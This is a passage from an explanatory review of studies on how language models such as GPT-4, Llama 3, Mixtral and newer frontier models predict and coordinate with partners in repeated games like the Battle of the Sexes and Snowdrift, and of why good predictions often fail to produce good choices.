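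They also calculate how much a model would have lost if it had always chosen the best response to its own predictions. If that loss is low and the actual loss is high, the model predicted well but did not choose the best responses to its predictions.

The idea came from games of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that made the same move 100 times. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the program's moves but lost 0.97 points a round, about the same as a player choosing at random. Random play is the equilibrium of this game, and nobody can exploit a player who uses it, but a player who always chose Paper would win every round against a partner that always plays Rock.

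### The Battle of the Sexes over 100 rounds

Riemer and colleagues also used Akata and colleagues' version of the Battle of the Sexes, but with ten times as many rounds. Most of the partners were programs that chose the same option in every round, so these games test whether a model can match a partner that never changes, not whether it takes turns. The main models were Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained on the larger model's output. DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason at length before it answers. For comparison, the researchers used a simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs.

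| Player and prompt | Partner | Moves predicted | Points lost per round | Loss if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, asked for its choice | One option | 97.3% | 2.06 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral, chain-of-thought | One option | 79.8% | 2.17 | 1.66 |
| Mixtral, social prompt | One option | 97.4% | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | One option | 97.2% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Tit-for-tat | 94.5% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
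| Learning program | One option | 98.7% | 0.21 | 0.09 |

With payoffs of 10 and 7, a loss of 2.06 points a round means Mixtral failed to match its partner in 21% to 29% of rounds. It mispredicted fewer than 3% of the moves, so bad predictions explain very few of these failures.

The social prompt is Akata and colleagues' SCoT. It gave Mixtral a correct prediction 97% of the time, but the model still lost about as many points as before.

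Adding a prediction made Llama 3 perform worse. It lost 1.39 points a round when the researchers posed the choice as a plain question, and 1.61 or 3.44 when they added a prediction, depending on how they obtained it. A player who always chose its preferred option would lose nothing with half of these partners and 7 points a round with the other half, or 3.5 on average. The 3.44 loss is close to that average, which suggests that Llama 3 almost always chose its preferred option in that case, although other mistakes could add up to the same figure.

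The researchers then told Llama 3 what its partner was about to do, so it no longer had to predict the move. It still lost 1.34 points a round, failing a test close to the one that would have settled whether GPT-4 was using its predictions. Two changes helped more than this information. Stressing in the prompt that the model should maximise its reward reduced the loss to 0.79, which supports the suspicion that SCoT helped GPT-4 partly by giving it a clearer goal. Three worked examples of good reasoning reduced the loss to 0.53, even though the prompt did not reveal the partner's move.

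Llama 3 also seems to have made little use of the payoffs. When Riemer and colleagues deleted them from the prompt that revealed the partner's move and stressed reward, the loss rose only from 0.79 to 0.88. Deleting the record of past rounds raised it to 2.06. They suspect that the models have trouble reasoning about payoffs over a long history. That difficulty would not be specific to social situations, and it may be smaller in a ten-round game.

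### What these results mean for GPT-4

The later experiments make the account of GPT-4's failure more plausible, because they show that other models can also predict well without using their predictions when they choose. They also weaken the case for SCoT as a general remedy. SCoT can help a model that chooses well once it has stated a prediction, as GPT-4 did when it was player 1, but it does little for a model that still chooses badly at that point.

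The later experiments don't show that GPT-4 failed for the same reason as Mixtral or Llama 3, since GPT-4's difficulty seems to have come before that last step.

How researchers obtain a model's prediction also affects its measured accuracy. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 75.9% when Riemer and colleagues asked for the partner's move in question-and-answer form instead of reading the prediction from the model's next-token probabilities. Testing with a single style of prompt, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4, may therefore overstate or understate what a model can predict.

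The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model did much better than Mixtral or Llama 3, and slightly better than the learning program. Its choices were also better than its own predictions would have justified, which reversed the usual gap. Training a model to reason may therefore improve its choices without improving its answers to questions about the other player. However, the researchers used the games' conventional action names instead of the original test's neutral letters, which could have helped the model recognise a familiar game.

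The distilled model's loss of only 0.05 points a round against the tit-for-tat partner probably isn't evidence of turn-taking. Tit-for-tat normally means copying the other player's last move. Against such a partner in the Battle of the Sexes, a player who always chooses its preferred option gets 10 points in every round after the first. This strategy is the best response, and base GPT-4 would have done very well with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response to a copying partner is to cooperate, the same model lost 4.79 points a round.

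### Newer models that match without taking turns

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had four newer models each play ten rounds against a copy of itself, with the original payoffs of 10 and 7. All except Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first tended to choose opposite options, but all four improved. By the last rounds, Claude was close to full coordination and GPT-4o had reached a moderate level, while Mistral Large still mismatched fairly often and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

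These averages combine games in five languages, with each player prompted to be either cooperative or selfish. Coordination fell sharply when players were told to be selfish, so some of the stubbornness came from the instructions. It is also unclear whether the OpenAI model was GPT-4o, as named in the results, or GPT-4, as named in the list of models.

Buscemi and colleagues measured only whether the players chose the same option. Claude's near-perfect coordination could therefore mean that two copies took turns, or that one copy got its preferred option every time. The players' combined score would not distinguish these cases, because it is the same in both.

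In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had two Llama 3 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models play copies of themselves for 50 rounds, and recorded which option the players settled on. When asked only for their choices, three of the four models coordinated almost perfectly by choosing player A's preferred option in essentially every round, even though player B's prompt showed that it would have earned more from the other option. The models may have been deferring to player A or, as the researchers acknowledge, favouring the option that came first in the prompt.

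When the models reasoned step by step before choosing, player B began to insist on its own option and, according to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, coordination declined. Their summary measure cannot confirm the decline by itself, because it ignores the order of the choices. It measures the distance between how often each player chose each option and the frequencies in the nearest equilibrium of a single round. With payoffs of 10 and 7, a pair that stayed on one option throughout would get a perfect score of 0, while a pair that took turns perfectly would score about 0.18. Scores in the reasoning conditions ranged from 0.03 to 0.39, so a pair in the middle of that range could have been taking turns or failing to choose the same option. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the one model that had not coordinated well without reasoning, reasoning reduced the distance from 0.30 to 0.03.

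The newest models in these experiments played only one round. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash that they were playing a copy of themselves. They scored each game from −1 to 1, where 0 is the result of the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Battle of the Sexes and two other games. In a game where matching gives one player 3 and the other 2, those scores would mean that the players match 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. Many smaller models did worse, and Google's Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which is close to never matching.

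Players can't take turns in a single round, but they must choose the same option once before they can start to alternate. GPT-5.6 Luna would often have done this in the first round, at least with a copy of itself. A single round doesn't show what it would do in round 2.

### Does talking help?

People took turns more often in Sibly and colleagues' experiment when they could exchange messages. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, the team behind *FAIRGAME*, tested a similar setup with language models in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025). Each player sent one message before every choice.

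On average, messages did not help. GPT-4o went from almost always mismatching to moderate coordination over ten rounds without messages, but improved only slightly with them and ended at a lower level. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them. The effect varied by language, and in Vietnamese Llama 4 earned at least as much with messages as without. Buscemi and colleagues caution that the results were unstable, with wide confidence intervals and fewer games than in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

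Messages probably help people because one player can propose taking turns and the other can agree. The researchers analysed the length of the models' messages, which doesn't show whether either model ever proposed this.

### Alternation without a convention

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari's *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about inferring turn-taking even from players switching every round, which would seem to be much better evidence than a high coordination rate. Four small models played copies of themselves for ten rounds in four games, which did not include the Battle of the Sexes. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its choice from one round to the next 94.4% of the time, and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B did so 91.7% of the time. Independent random choices would produce a rate of at most 50%.

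The two models did this even in a game called Harmony, where taking turns would make no sense because one option is better for each player whatever the other does.

Snowdrift is more revealing, because players really can take turns in it. Each player can cooperate or hold out, and the payoffs are as follows:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
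| **Player 1 holds out** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

To take turns here, the players have to make opposite choices, with one holding out while the other cooperates. Each then averages 3 points a round, the same as if both always cooperated. If they switch in step, both making the same choice each round, they alternate between 3 points each and nothing, averaging 1.5, half of what they would earn by taking turns. Both players alternated perfectly in 583 of 600 Qwen games and 526 of 599 Granite games, but 88.2% of those Qwen pairs and 79.7% of those Granite pairs moved in step.

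In the Battle of the Sexes, the same habit of switching every round could look like good coordination, because turn-taking there requires both players to switch options together. Two copies with this habit would not be responding to each other, but if they started with the same option, they would match in all ten rounds and earn 85 points each. If they started with different options, they would never match.

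Even a perfect score against Akata and colleagues' alternating player would not rule this out. A model that opened with its preferred option and then switched every round would earn all 85 points without using its partner's moves. With a partner that never switched, the same model would match only half the time, so success with both kinds of partner would be much better evidence of adaptation.

In experiments by Lorè and colleagues, players nearly stopped switching when they exchanged a sentence before each round. The switching rate fell by 83.2 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite. Average payoffs across the four models and four games rose because the players more often settled on the cooperative outcome. Repeating the same choice is useful in those games, but in the Battle of the Sexes it would leave one player with the worse outcome in every round.

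### Frontier models and the alternating partner

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) comes closest to repeating the original test on recent frontier models. It covers 25 models and 38 games, and uses the same prompt structure as Akata and colleagues. It includes two versions of the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. The second version swaps which option each player prefers, to check for bias towards a label.

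Affonso let the models write thousands of tokens before choosing, while GPT-4 had been limited to one in the original experiment. Affonso also set the temperature to 1 instead of 0 and shuffled the order of the options from round to round. A better result than GPT-4's could therefore come from the chance to reason in writing or from a better model.

Coordination rates across the 25 models range from 0.62 to 0.85, and Affonso concludes that models from different companies have converged in this respect. But each rate is an average over six games, some much easier than the Battle of the Sexes. In the two versions of the stag hunt, both players do best by choosing the same option, and they prefer the same one. In another game, they only have to make the same choice. One of the six, matching pennies, is not a coordination game, since one player wins when the choices match and the other wins when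 they differ.

Suppose a model matched its partner in every round of the three easier games and in half the rounds of matching pennies. If it then matched in only half the rounds of both versions of the Battle of the Sexes, as GPT-4 did with the alternating player, its average would still be 0.75, with all six games weighted equally. That is well inside the reported range, so the pooled figures are compatible with either the same failure that Akata and colleagues found or real improvement.

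In the study's coordination games, the models faced three fixed programs: one that always chose option A, one that always chose option B, and one that alternated. The plan was for nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to play each program once in each game. Using all three programs could distinguish a model that adapts to its partner from one that is stubborn and one that switches by habit.

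Affonso does not report the results of these pairings or a coordination rate for the Battle of the Sexes alone, so the published figures do not show whether the frontier models of early 2026 would take turns with an alternating partner. The study's dataset, which Affonso describes as public, includes the choices from every round and should contain the answer for at least some of these models. The number of games per frontier model varies from 304 to 521, so a few pairings may be missing. One game per pairing would also provide as little evidence as the single games in Akata and colleagues' main comparison.
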